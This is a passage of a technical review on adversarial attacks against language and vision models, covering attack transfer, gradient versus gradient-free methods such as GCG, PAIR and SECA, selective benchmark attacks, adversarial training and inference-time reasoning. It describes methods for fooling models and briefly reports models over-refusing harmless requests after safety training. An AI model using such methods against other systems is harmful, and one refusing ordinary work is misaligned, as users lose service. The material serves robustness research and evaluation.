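Chen and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between LVR, Monet and SkiLa, three visual models that reason in vectors. They optimized altered images on each model and tested them on all three. They used only questions that all three models had answered correctly before the attack, so clean accuracy is 100%. Each cell gives accuracy on V*, MMVP and MMStar, in that order.

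| Images optimized on | LVR | Monet | SkiLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LVR | 0.00% / 2.63% / 17.50% | 1.59% / 96.05% / 52.50% | 7.94% / 31.58% / 37.50% |
| Monet | 38.10% / 97.37% / 47.50% | 3.17% / 5.26% / 17.50% | 33.33% / 94.74% / 55.00% |
| SkiLa | 6.35% / 17.11% / 30.00% | 0.00% / 97.37% / 42.50% | 6.35% / 1.32% / 10.00% |

Images optimized on SkiLa reduced Monet's accuracy to zero on V* but left it at 97.37% on MMVP. The percentages suggest samples of only 63 questions for V* and 76 for MMVP, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. Both models derive from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so an attack can fail to transfer even between models built on the same base.

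Chen and colleagues suggest that image size may contribute. MMVP images measure 224 by 224 pixels, while V* images average 1,125 by 773, about 17 times as many pixels. More pixels give the attacker more small effects to add up, as in the linear example. But size can't be the whole explanation, because attacks between LVR and SkiLa did transfer on the small MMVP images, and only attacks to and from Monet failed.

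An attacker can also design an attack to work on one model but not others, for instance to lower a competitor's ranking. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) edited 285 MMLU questions to make one model fail while two others kept answering correctly. They used the target model's probabilities instead of gradients to guide the search for edits.

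They first ran two standard attacks without requiring that the edits leave the other models' accuracy intact. BAE, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT, lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy from 74% to 52%. The same edits lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 8 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 9. Whichever of the three models was the target, the other two lost about a third to a half as much accuracy as it did. DeepWordBug, which makes typos, transferred less well. It lowered the target models' accuracy by 8 to 15 points and the others' by at most 5.

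Dubrovsky and colleagues then changed the search to accept only edits that fooled the target and left the other two models' answers correct. With Mistral-7B as the target, BAE lowered its accuracy from 59% to 46%, while Qwen2-7B stayed at 74% and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 69% to 71%. The method also worked within a model family, lowering Qwen2-7B's accuracy by 16 points and raising that of the smaller Qwen2-1.5B by 4. Because the search checked every edit against all the models, these results show that selective edits exist but not how often they arise by chance.

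### Longer reasoning with the same answers

An attack can transfer without causing wrong answers. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* used GCG to find ten-token suffixes that make a model reason longer before it answers. It found them using two small surrogate models distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, one based on LLaMA and the other on Qwen. The table shows how the suffixes affected four other models on GSM8K problems.

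| Target | Change in output length, LLaMA suffixes | Change in output length, Qwen suffixes | Change in accuracy, LLaMA / Qwen suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | +297 tokens | +647 tokens | −2 / −3 points |
| o3-mini | +245 tokens | +596 tokens | +1 / 0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −87 tokens | +260 tokens | −2 / −4 points |
| QWQ | −157 tokens | +657 tokens | −3 / +2 points |

The test used a sample of 50 problems, so accuracy changes this small could easily be chance. These attacks can be called "transferable" for their effect on the cost of running the model, but not for their effect on its accuracy.

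The paper states that DeepSeek-R1 and QWQ both use Qwen's tokenizer, and suggests that this is why the Qwen suffixes worked better on them. But the Qwen suffixes also worked better on the two OpenAI models, which the paper does not list as sharing that tokenizer. They added 350 more tokens than the LLaMA suffixes on o1-mini and 351 more on o3-mini, close to the 347 more on DeepSeek-R1, so the Qwen suffixes may simply be stronger. The difference was much larger only on QWQ, at 814 tokens. This suggests an additional benefit there, but it may come from other similarities between QWQ and the Qwen surrogate.

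*Inducing Overthink* (2026) found a similar effect without gradients. An evolutionary search on Qwen3-14B produced inputs that lengthened the output of four other reasoning models, though by less than inputs found by searching on each of those models directly.

### How good are today's surrogates?

Models with public weights are now close to the best closed models in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

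Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions.

However, a capable surrogate may still differ from the target model. Transfer depends on whether the same changes to the input mislead both models, which can't be determined by comparing their scores. Two models that each get 90 of 100 questions right may miss the same ten or ten entirely different ones. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) found large differences between capable models when it applied the same 13 kinds of alteration to competition mathematics problems, without tailoring them to any model. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 52%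 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The paper attributes Claude's result to safety training that leads it to mistake oddly formatted text for an attack.

Weak surrogates have also worked well, including Mistral-7B, which was far less accurate than ChatGPT, and Li's decision trees, which could not process sentences. Attacks built on Alpaca-7B transferred better than attacks built on two larger models. The strongest open models also take a lot of compute to use as surrogates, because GCG has to run the surrogate on every candidate text.

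An attacker would have trouble finding a surrogate trained on the same data as the target. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its training data.

No study published in 2026 appears to have measured how much accuracy the leading closed models lose to a gradient attack built on open models. The closest is *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which alters exercises so that AI assistants give a particular wrong answer, as a way to detect cheating. It optimized the alterations on six surrogate models at once, using a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method. After 100 steps, all six gave the chosen wrong answer on 70% of the samples.

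The closed targets were smaller or older OpenAI models: GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and three versions of GPT-4.1. On GPT-5.4 Nano, a typical version of the attack changed 13 correct answers to the wrong answer the attacker chose. That count leaves out any other wrong answers the alterations caused, so it doesn't measure the full loss of accuracy. The Nano models gave the attacker's answer more often than the larger versions did.

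*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) covers newer closed models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, but its attack adds a truthful sentence to the input and is not known to use gradients. With up to ten attempts per question, the attack turned an average of 55% of the closed models' correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 80% for the open models. Sentences the attacker chose without any feedback from the target also caused substantial errors in both groups.

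## How much does seeing the gradient help?

An attacker who has a model's weights can run any attack that needs only the model's scores or answers, so having the weights can never weaken the best possible attack. Only experiments can show whether today's gradient methods beat today's gradient-free ones. Experiments so far suggest that the gradient makes a very large difference in attacks on images. In attacks on text, attackers usually also test each candidate input by running the model, and researchers have rarely measured how much the gradient adds to that testing.

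### What more access guarantees

Suppose all attackers face the same limits on edits and computation. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attack methods that a level of access permits, and $S(a)$ the success rate of method $a$. An attacker who has the weights can read the model's probabilities and ignore the gradient, and an attacker who has the probabilities can ignore everything except the answer. Therefore

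$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{answers}}} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{scores}}} S(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{weights}}} S(a)$$

This inequality compares the best possible methods at each level of access, and nobody knows what those are. An experiment tests particular methods, so its result is only a minimum for what an attacker with that access or more could achieve. If a score-based attack fools a model on 61% of questions and GCG fools it on 24%, the inequality still holds, because an attacker with the weights can also run the score-based attack and reach at least 61%.

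Computing the gradient requires a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. The attacker could use that computation to test more candidates instead. If the gradient ranks candidates poorly, a method that relies on it can do worse than one that doesn't.

### Guided typos and random typos

The simplest test compares gradient-guided edits with the same number of random ones. Gan and colleagues did this with four typos per question. In their random control, they picked the words and letters at random and drew the typos from the same four types. Mistral-7B's accuracy was:

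| Question | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 43.7% | 50.0% | 56.6% | 50.1% |
| Four random typos | 39.2% | 48.4% | 54.8% | 47.5% |
| Four guided typos | 27.1% | 39.1% | 48.3% | 38.2% |

The random typos lowered accuracy by 2.6 points on average, and the guided ones lowered it by 11.9. The attack clearly found unusually harmful typos, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the gradient. Unlike the random control, the guided attack also tested a batch of candidates before each edit and kept the one with the lowest loss.

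Testing alone could explain much of the gap. Suppose 5% of the possible typos in a question would do serious damage. One random typo then has a 5% chance of being harmful, but an attacker who tests 20 has a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of finding at least one that is. If a gradient shortlist raises the share of harmful typos to 15%, that chance rises to 96%. In this hypothetical example, testing adds 59 percentage points and the gradient adds 32. An attacker with score access can test typos without a gradient, so the missing control is an attack that chooses among random typos by measured loss.

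### How well does the gradient rank token swaps?

Cardoso and colleagues examined the ranking directly. They used the same estimate for each token swap as GCG, but their goal was to activate chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights, rather than to cause wrong answers.

One experiment used 50 features and started from texts that earlier GCG runs had passed through. It generated 64 new candidates with tokens drawn from the 1,024 with the best gradient estimates, and another 64 without the gradient, using tokens to which the model assigned high probability in that position. Each candidate was then run through the model to see whether it was an improvement.

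Improvements were nearly as common at the bottom of the shortlist as at the top. If the estimate were accurate, most would have come from the top. The largest improvements, however, did come disproportionately from the top ranks. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, they also found more improvements among the better-ranked tokens.

The estimate also had a systematic weakness. Among the tokens to which the model assigned high probability, the estimate ranked some improvements at the very bottom, so a gradient shortlist would leave them out. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

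This noisy ranking is compatible with the large effect of guided typos. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so a shortlist of 1,024 is the top 0.4%. The gradient may separate this group from much worse tokens even if it can't order the tokens within it. A search also keeps only the best candidate at each step, so if nine candidates lower the loss by 0.01 and one lowers it by 0.5, only the last one matters. Large improvements were more common at the top of the ranking.

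The typo attack also uses the gradient for an easier task, finding which words the loss is sensitive to. GCG uses it to predict the effect of replacing a token with one whose embedding is far away.

In the feature search, GCG had only a small advantage over BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients and adds tokens to which the model assigns high probability. GCG found the stronger text for 56% of 486 features. It did better in the model's early layers, while BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. Cardoso and colleagues' method, which combines beam search with gradient-guided swaps, beat GCG on 70% of the features and BEAST on 84%.

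A cleaner control keeps the GCG loop and changes only the source of the candidates. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, ran the loop with and without gradient guidance and found that the average loss curves were very close. However, they were trying to explain why GCG almost never worked on a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The gradient may be more useful on a model that GCG can fool.

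### A rough gradient, and no gradient

Another way to test the gradient's value is to make it less accurate. Ciosek and colleagues did this with their formula for predicting the gradient without a backward pass, which they tested on prompts that models normally refuse. In a single-step attack on Qwen3-4B's embeddings, using the predicted gradient instead of the exact one lowered the success rate from 12.6% to 6.8% but made the attack about twelve times faster, at 60.5 prompts per second instead of 5.1.

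With ten steps on another model, Qwen2.5-3B, the success rate fell much further, from 72% to 19%. Ciosek and colleagues suggest that the prediction errors build up from step to step. In GCG on the same model, the predicted gradient made no clear difference (51%, compared with 49% for the exact one).

An embedding attack follows the gradient directly, so a less accurate gradient weakens it. GCG measures the real loss of its candidates, so it can tolerate errors in the gradient, though it isn't clear how large they could be before GCG got worse. Random suffixes succeeded on only 6% of the prompts, but Ciosek and colleagues point out that this control, like the random typos, didn't involve testing candidates by their loss.

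The speed figures don't include the time spent training the formula. In one setting, an attacker would have to attack about 1,300 to 2,100 prompts to save as much time as the training took.

Chen and colleagues' study of latent reasoning models allows a more direct comparison for images. They also tried hill climbing, an attack that makes small changes to the image and keeps those that help, using the model's answer probabilities but no gradient. The visual model LVR started with an accuracy of 70.7% on MMVP. Hill climbing lowered that to 57.3% after 50 queries and 49.3% after 300, while 50 steps with the gradient lowered it to 3.3%. Those 50 steps take about as much computation as 150 forward passes, so the gradient attack lowered accuracy much further than the 300-query attack while using less computation.

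The difference is so large because one backward pass gives a useful direction for every pixel value in the image, while one query gives a single number. The gradient should help most when there are far more possible edits than the attacker can test. When GCG has 640,000 single swaps to choose from, using the gradient to make a shortlist saves a lot of testing. If the rules allow only eight synonyms at each of 15 positions, there are 120 single swaps, and an attacker with score access can test them all. Strict limits on changes in meaning therefore probably make the gradient less useful, at least for attacks that change one word at a time.

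### Different levels of access on the same questions

In August 2026, Sharma and colleagues compared attacks that use different levels of access under a strict limit on meaning. The models had to answer questions from documents supplied in the prompt, and the attacker could change only the question. There were three question sets:

- FailSafeQA has long financial documents, such as company filings.
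- ANAH-v2 has passages about events, places and public figures.
- FaithEval has documents that deliberately contradict common knowledge, so a model has to rely on the document instead of its memory.

An attack succeeded if the model answered the original question faithfully but the altered one unfaithfully, and if the two questions were equivalent, meaning each entailed the other. A language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, judged faithfulness and entailment. The two human reviewers agreed with it more closely on faithfulness (Cohen's kappa of 0.80 and 0.86) than on equivalence. The target models always chose the most probable next token, so random variation in their answers could not produce a success.

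Four of the attacks changed the wording of the question. GCG replaced words with candidates from BERT, ranked by gradient. AutoDAN used the same kind of replacements without the gradient. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrote the question using a judge's comments on the target's answers. SECA also used a language model to reword the question, but kept the rewordings that made "Unable to answer" more probable. The table gives success rates averaged over five open models with one to eight billion weights, and the lowest and highest result for any one model and question set.

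| Attack | What it used from the target | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient and scores | 9.8% | 2.7% | 19.1% | 0% to 27.3% |
| AutoDAN | Scores | 1.1% | 0.4% | 5.6% | 0% to 10.7% |
| PAIR | Answers | 15.1% | 16.0% | 31.0% | 4.2% to 48.1% |
| SECA | Scores | 31.9% | 22.9% | 48.6% | 14.6% to 60.7% |

A fifth attack, SRA, left the question intact and added up to three tokens after it. It succeeded in 6% to 82% of cases. In one example, a single added letter led a small Llama model to treat an open question as multiple choice, invent options and pick a wrong one.

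Attacks that saw only answers also worked on closed models. For these, Sharma and colleagues changed SECA to keep the rewordings whose answers the judge rated least faithful. Each cell gives the success rate of PAIR, then that of this version of SECA:

| Closed model | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 24.0% / 16.0% | 16.0% / 14.0% | 34.9% / 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 20.4% / 25.0% | 18.0% / 22.0% | 50.0% / 52.3% |
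| GPT-5-mini | 14.9% / 25.0% | 22.0% / 24.0% | 41.7% / 70.3% |
| GPT-5-chat | 20.8% / 16.3% | 24.0% / 10.0% | 45.7% / 56.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12.2% / 51.1% | 18.0% / 40.0% | 41.5% / 57.1% |

On FaithEval, the answer-only version of SECA lowered GPT-5-mini's share of faithful answers from 72% to 22%. The paper reports a sample size of 100, but every accuracy for the closed models is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 questions per set. With 50 questions, a success rate of 25% has a standard error of about 6 points, so many of the differences between PAIR and SECA could be due to chance.

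### Why GCG came out behind

The attacks differed in much more than their access, so we can't conclude from these results that the gradient is of little use, or even a hindrance.

GCG's main problem was that it often changed the meaning of the questions. Sharma and colleagues tested it on the two smallest models with several limits on sentence similarity. GCG made the models fail on 80% to 100% of the questions, but at most 20% still counted as successes after the judge removed questions whose meaning had changed. These percentages are consistent with samples of only about 15 questions, though the drop is too large to be chance.

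SECA avoids this problem by checking equivalence during the search, while with GCG the judge checked it only at the end. Rewording a whole sentence can also change its grammar and word order while keeping the meaning, which swapping single words rarely can. The gap between GCG and SECA therefore reflects how each method proposes and checks its edits, as well as its access to the model.

The judge's errors also affect the comparison, because it accepted some rewrites that a person might reject. One of GCG's published successes replaced "number of shares" with "number per share", which means something different. One of PAIR's turned a request for the best description of a disease into a question about how to classify an organism.

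The budgets also differed. GCG could test up to 6,400 candidates (64 in each of 100 steps), one-fortieth of the 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. AutoDAN had at most 20 steps with a batch size of 4. SECA had at most 20 rounds, but each round also used other language models to write and check rewordings.

The comparison between GCG and AutoDAN is the closest to a fair one, because both used replacements from BERT, the same kind of similarity filter and the same target string. GCG had the higher success rate in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, tied in three and was lower in one. This fits with the gradient helping, but GCG could also test up to 80 times as many candidates, which might explain the whole difference.

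Similarly, SECA did better than PAIR in 14 of the 15 combinations and tied in the other. This suggests scores are more useful than answers alone, but the two attacks also differed in their objectives and rewording instructions.

The kinds of errors also differed. GCG, AutoDAN and the score-based version of SECA all aimed for the response "Unable to answer", and the model declined to answer or hedged in 40% of GCG's successes and 56% of SECA's. On the closed models, where the attacks aimed for any unfaithful answer, the share was about 23%, and faulty reasoning was the most common error. A confident wrong answer would probably mislead a user more than a refusal or a hedge.

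### A worst case cannot be compared with an average

Chen and colleagues also report "white-box" and "black-box" results on text in their study of latent reasoning models, but the two tests measure different things. In the white-box test, they used GCG to find a separate prefix for each problem. In the black-box test, they put each of 30 sentences in front of every problem. The sentences were simple statements containing a number, such as "A week has 7 days," chosen in advance and not adapted to the model's answers.

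The table shows the share of originally correct GSM8K answers that stayed correct. For GCG, which used five-token prefixes, this is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy. For the fixed sentences, it is the average over all 30.

| Model | Correct answers left after GCG | Correct answers left after a fixed sentence, on average |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (text) | 79% | 86% |
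| Llama-3.2-1B (text) | 62% | 73% |
| CODI | 7% | 64% |
| RoT | 17% | 47% |
| PCCoT | 2% | 44% |
| SIM-CoT | 2% | 40% |
| CoLaR | 1% | 32% |

For CODI, the difference between 7% and 64% comes partly from selection, not just from the gradient. GCG could test up to 1,200 candidates per problem and use the most damaging one, while the average includes sentences that did no harm. An attacker without a gradient could also try all 30 sentences on each problem and use whichever one works.

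Chen and colleagues also use a stricter measure that counts a problem as correct only if the model answers it correctly with all 30 sentences. An average loss of 36% of CODI's correct answers could leave anywhere from 64% to none of them correct on this measure, depending on whether the same answers fail each time. The stricter measure is closer to a worst case, but it covers only 30 hand-written sentences, while a search could try arbitrary tokens.

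The two tests therefore can't show how much of the damage an attacker could do without the gradient.

### An experiment that would isolate the gradient

A fair test would give every attacker the same model, questions, permitted edits, target answer and amount of computation. To keep the judge from favoring one attack, the researchers could list the permitted edits in advance and have people confirm that each one preserves the correct answer. For combinations of edits, people would need to check the final questions as well. The attackers would then differ only in the signal they use:

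| Source of candidates | How the attacker chooses among them | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | None |
| Random | By whether the answer turns wrong | Answers |
| Random | By measured loss | Scores |
| Gradient shortlist | At random | Weights |
| Gradient shortlist | By measured loss | Weights |

If the attacker always chooses by measured loss, comparing candidates shortlisted using the gradient with random ones would show how much the gradient adds to testing. A second comparison, between choosing by measured loss and choosing at random, would show how much the testing itself adds.

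*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) is a precedent for controlling the search in this way. It compared search algorithms for text attacks while holding the permitted edits or the search effort constant, but it covered only attacks that don't use gradients.

Attacks given the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) measured the computation per step for several attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. One GCG step used as much computation as 3.4 PAIR steps, and one step of the original AutoDAN used as much as nearly five GCG steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses floating-point operations, the individual calculations a processor performs, as a common unit. It counts the operations in forward and backward passes through the target and in calls to any attacker or judge model.

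Both attackers should get the same amount of computation, including what it takes to compute the gradient. A forward and a backward pass together take about as much computation as three forward passes, so if the attacker without the gradient tests 64 candidates per step, the attacker with it should test 61. Researchers should report success at several budgets, since using the gradient to shortlist candidates might help early in a search and matter less once random testing has tried more of them.

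Researchers would also need to repeat each search, because variation between runs could easily hide a small benefit from the gradient. In the repeated GCG runs by Cardoso and colleagues, results from the same starting text typically varied by 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text.

*Claudini* comes close to this design. It compared 33 published methods, including some that don't use gradients, and gave them all the same budget of floating-point operations and the same number of tokens. But the methods differed in many details besides their use of the gradient, and their ranking on random target sequences may not hold for wrong answers to ordinary questions.

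### Testing a model when you have its weights

Evaluators who have the weights should run attacks from every level of access, because a real attacker could use any of them. In the August 2026 comparison, Llama 3.1 8B answered 53% of the original FaithEval questions faithfully, but 40% under GCG, 39% under PAIR and 22% under SECA. An evaluator who ran only GCG would have missed the larger drop from SECA, which needs less access.

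Better still, evaluators can combine the attacks question by question and count an answer as robust only if it survives all of them. Different attacks may succeed on different questions, so the share of robust answers can be lower than under any single attack. Evaluators should apply the same check on meaning to every attack, and people should review a sample of the successes.

The gradient is most worth computing when an attack alters images or embeddings, or adds text that can contain any token. When an attack must preserve a question's meaning, evaluators should put more of the budget into rewordings by a language model. They can also run GCG with random candidates in place of the gradient shortlist, which takes little extra programming. If that version does just as well, the gradient adds nothing on that model and task, and a low success rate for GCG is weak evidence that the model would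 resist other attacks.

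## Do larger models, longer reasoning or adversarial training reduce the losses?

Making a model larger doesn't reliably protect it. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, greatly lowers attack success rates, but mainly for attacks similar to those used in training. Longer reasoning has helped against several attacks on text, but much less against altered images. Some defenses only seem to work because they disrupt the attacker's search, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness until further tests confirm it.

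### Size alone

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers they built from two families of language models. The ten Pythia models, all trained on the same text, became classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights. The models from Qwen2.5, a newer family, had 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Every classifier was trained on 20,000 examples per task.

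The models were tested on six tasks. Two were detecting spam and judging film reviews (IMDB). In two others, Helpful and Harmless, the model chooses which of two conversations shows an AI assistant behaving better. In PasswordMatch, it decides whether two passwords are the same, and in WordLength, it decides which of two words is longer.

All the attacks add text to the end of the prompt. GCG adds 10 tokens and tests 128 candidates per step. A random attack also adds 10 tokens and redraws all of them until the model answers incorrectly. BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients, adds 25 tokens. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, the prompt tells the model to ignore anything after the last word, so the added text can't change the correct answer. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked a sample by hand for such changes.

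On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Better clean accuracy can't explain why size helped on film reviews but not on WordLength, because clean accuracy rose by about as much on WordLength (from 88% to 96%) as on film reviews (from 86% to 96%).

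Size mattered less in Qwen2.5. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and Harmless, but not on spam and not clearly on Helpful. Howe and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrower range of sizes. They also suspect that the small Qwen2.5 models benefited from training text written by larger models.

*The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded less often against larger models, mostly in tests of refusals, but it covers only three models, each from a different family.

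### What more computation buys the attacker

These comparisons used short attacks, with 10 steps of GCG on three tasks and 2 on the others. More steps raise the success rate. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a \log_{10}\kappa + b$$

Here $\rho$ is the attack success rate, $\kappa$ is the attacker's computation, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted to the results. The fraction on the left is the odds of success. If $a$ is 1 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time, ten times the computation raises the rate to about 9%, and a hundred times to about 50%. The success rate after a few steps is therefore a poor guide to how often a longer attack would succeed.

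Larger Pythia models took more attack steps to fool than smaller ones, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step takes more computation on a larger model, so an attacker with a fixed amount of computation can run fewer steps. Howe and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the attack's computation by the computation used in the model's original training. By this measure, larger models were still usually harder to attack, with some exceptions, such as the BEAST attack on the spam task.

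### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training combines the two uses of the gradient, raising the loss by changing the input and lowering it by changing the weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in T(x)} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximization is the attack. For each training example $x$ with correct answer $y$, it searches a set $T(x)$ of permitted changes for the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on these attacked examples. For text, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so developers run an attack such as GCG and use the best result it finds. They also have to choose $T(x)$ in advance, and a real attacker may use changes outside it.

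Howe and colleagues trained their classifiers in rounds:

1. They attacked 200 training examples with GCG, using the model's current weights.
2. They added the attacked examples to a growing pool.
3. They trained the model on 1,000 examples, up to 800 of them from the pool and the rest unaltered. In choosing from the pool, they favored recent examples and those with a high loss.
4. They repeated the process with a longer attack, going from 8 steps of GCG in the early rounds to 64 at the end.

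On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training lowered GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size tested. Accuracy on unattacked inputs usually stayed level or rose.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given success rate. But each round takes more computation on a larger model, and larger models needed more computation in total. Large models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not grow.

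The protection also worked against BEAST and against GCG with 128 steps, twice as many as in training, but it depended on where the attacker put the tokens. All the training attacks had added them at the end. When GCG inserted them 90% of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on spam, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When GCG put the tokens at the start, no model was reliably protected.

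### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the results lie roughly on straight lines, which means that

$$A \propto D^{s}$$

where $A$ is the attacker's computation, $D$ is the defender's and $s$ is the slope of the line. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied. If it is 0.5, doubling the defender's computation multiplies the attacker's by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41, so the attacker needs 41% more. An attacker who also doubles their computation then has more than enough, and the success rate rises above 2%. To double the attacker's cost, the defender would have to spend four times as much.

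However, attacking larger models took more compute relative to defending them. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. They extrapolate from models with at most 12 billion weights. The two amounts also cover different things, because the defender trains the model once, while $A$ is the compute needed to attack a single input.

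### Cheaper training with altered embeddings

Running GCG throughout training takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced it with small changes to the embeddings. Each of these attacks takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes. R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes, takes 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes per example. The new method also used fewer training steps, so the whole training took 299 times less computation than R2D2.

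No typed text produces such embeddings, but in tests on five models with 2 to 7 billion weights, the training still mostly protected against attacks that use real tokens. The same fine-tuning without the attack gave no protection. The loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG, though the reported p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only four models. All these tests measured refusals, so they don't show how many exam questions a model would still answer correctly under attack.

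The training also made the models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks, including exam questions. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the settings on one small model and got results that ranged from robust but useless to slightly more accurate but less robust than the original. They also found a flaw in how researchers measure this decline. Tests such as MMLU usually leave out the chat formatting that the attacks include, so a model can score well on the test and still refuse harmless requests in a chat, as the R2D2 model often did.

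Later work tries to improve this trade-off. *MixAT* (2025) trains on embedding attacks and some text attacks, but GCG remained its main weakness. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified attention model to analyze why training on altered embeddings can protect against altered text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on suffixes of length *n* can protect against suffixes of length on the order of *n*².

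In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained DeBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, to classify film reviews, then measured its accuracy under three attacks. TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug makes typos.

| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
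| With altered embeddings (PGD) | 88.24% | 19.92% | 26.70% | 26.05% |
| With DeepWordBug's altered texts | 87.12% | 22.36% | 26.11% | 37.43% |

Training with altered embeddings raised accuracy under attack by 2 to 6 points. Training on texts generated by DeepWordBug raised accuracy under that attack by 17 points, but by less than 6 points under the other two attacks. After either kind of training, the model still got most of the attacked reviews wrong.

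Adversarial training has helped more with images. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier, trained on about five billion examples, that correctly labels 83.9% of clean images and 71% of attacked ones. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Under the same limit, an attack cut the visual model LVR's accuracy from 72% to almost zero.

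### More time to reason

Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether a reasoning model resists attacks better when it reasons for longer, without any adversarial training. They had o1-preview and o1-mini, both from 2024, add and multiply two-digit numbers and solve problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each prompt told the model to ignore a marked passage, which the attacker could fill with anything. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7.

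One attack showed the target model many example problems answered the way the attacker wanted. In another, a language model wrote up to 25 attempts, using the failures to improve the next one. When the attacker's effort was held fixed, the success rate generally fell toward zero as the target model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose at first, apparently because the target model needed some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instruction, such as multiplying by 7.

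In the white-box attack, Zaremba and colleagues filled the passage with trained vectors instead of text. Backpropagation can't pass through the choice of each generated token, so they sampled the model's reasoning on training problems and kept it fixed. They then adjusted the vectors to make the model more likely to produce that reasoning followed by the attacker's answer, and tested the vectors on new problems.

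Without a size limit, the vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of ordinary embeddings, and a few were enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. Zaremba and colleagues therefore also tested vectors capped at the length of an average embedding. More reasoning helped against both versions of the attack on nearly all the tasks, but with enough vectors, even the capped version remained quite effective at the longest reasoning they tested.

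More reasoning did not help in every case:

- When people themselves disagreed about whether an answer broke a rule, attackers found loopholes that longer reasoning did not close.
- A "think less" attack shortened the reasoning itself. It worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A developer can watch for unusually short reasoning.
- At most settings, the attack succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model gets stuck in unproductive loops. Harder problems might also cause both the long reasoning and the errors.

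### Replications and replies

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated part of this work on 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They measured whether a model ignored instructions planted in a document, not whether it answered questions correctly. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000 tokens.

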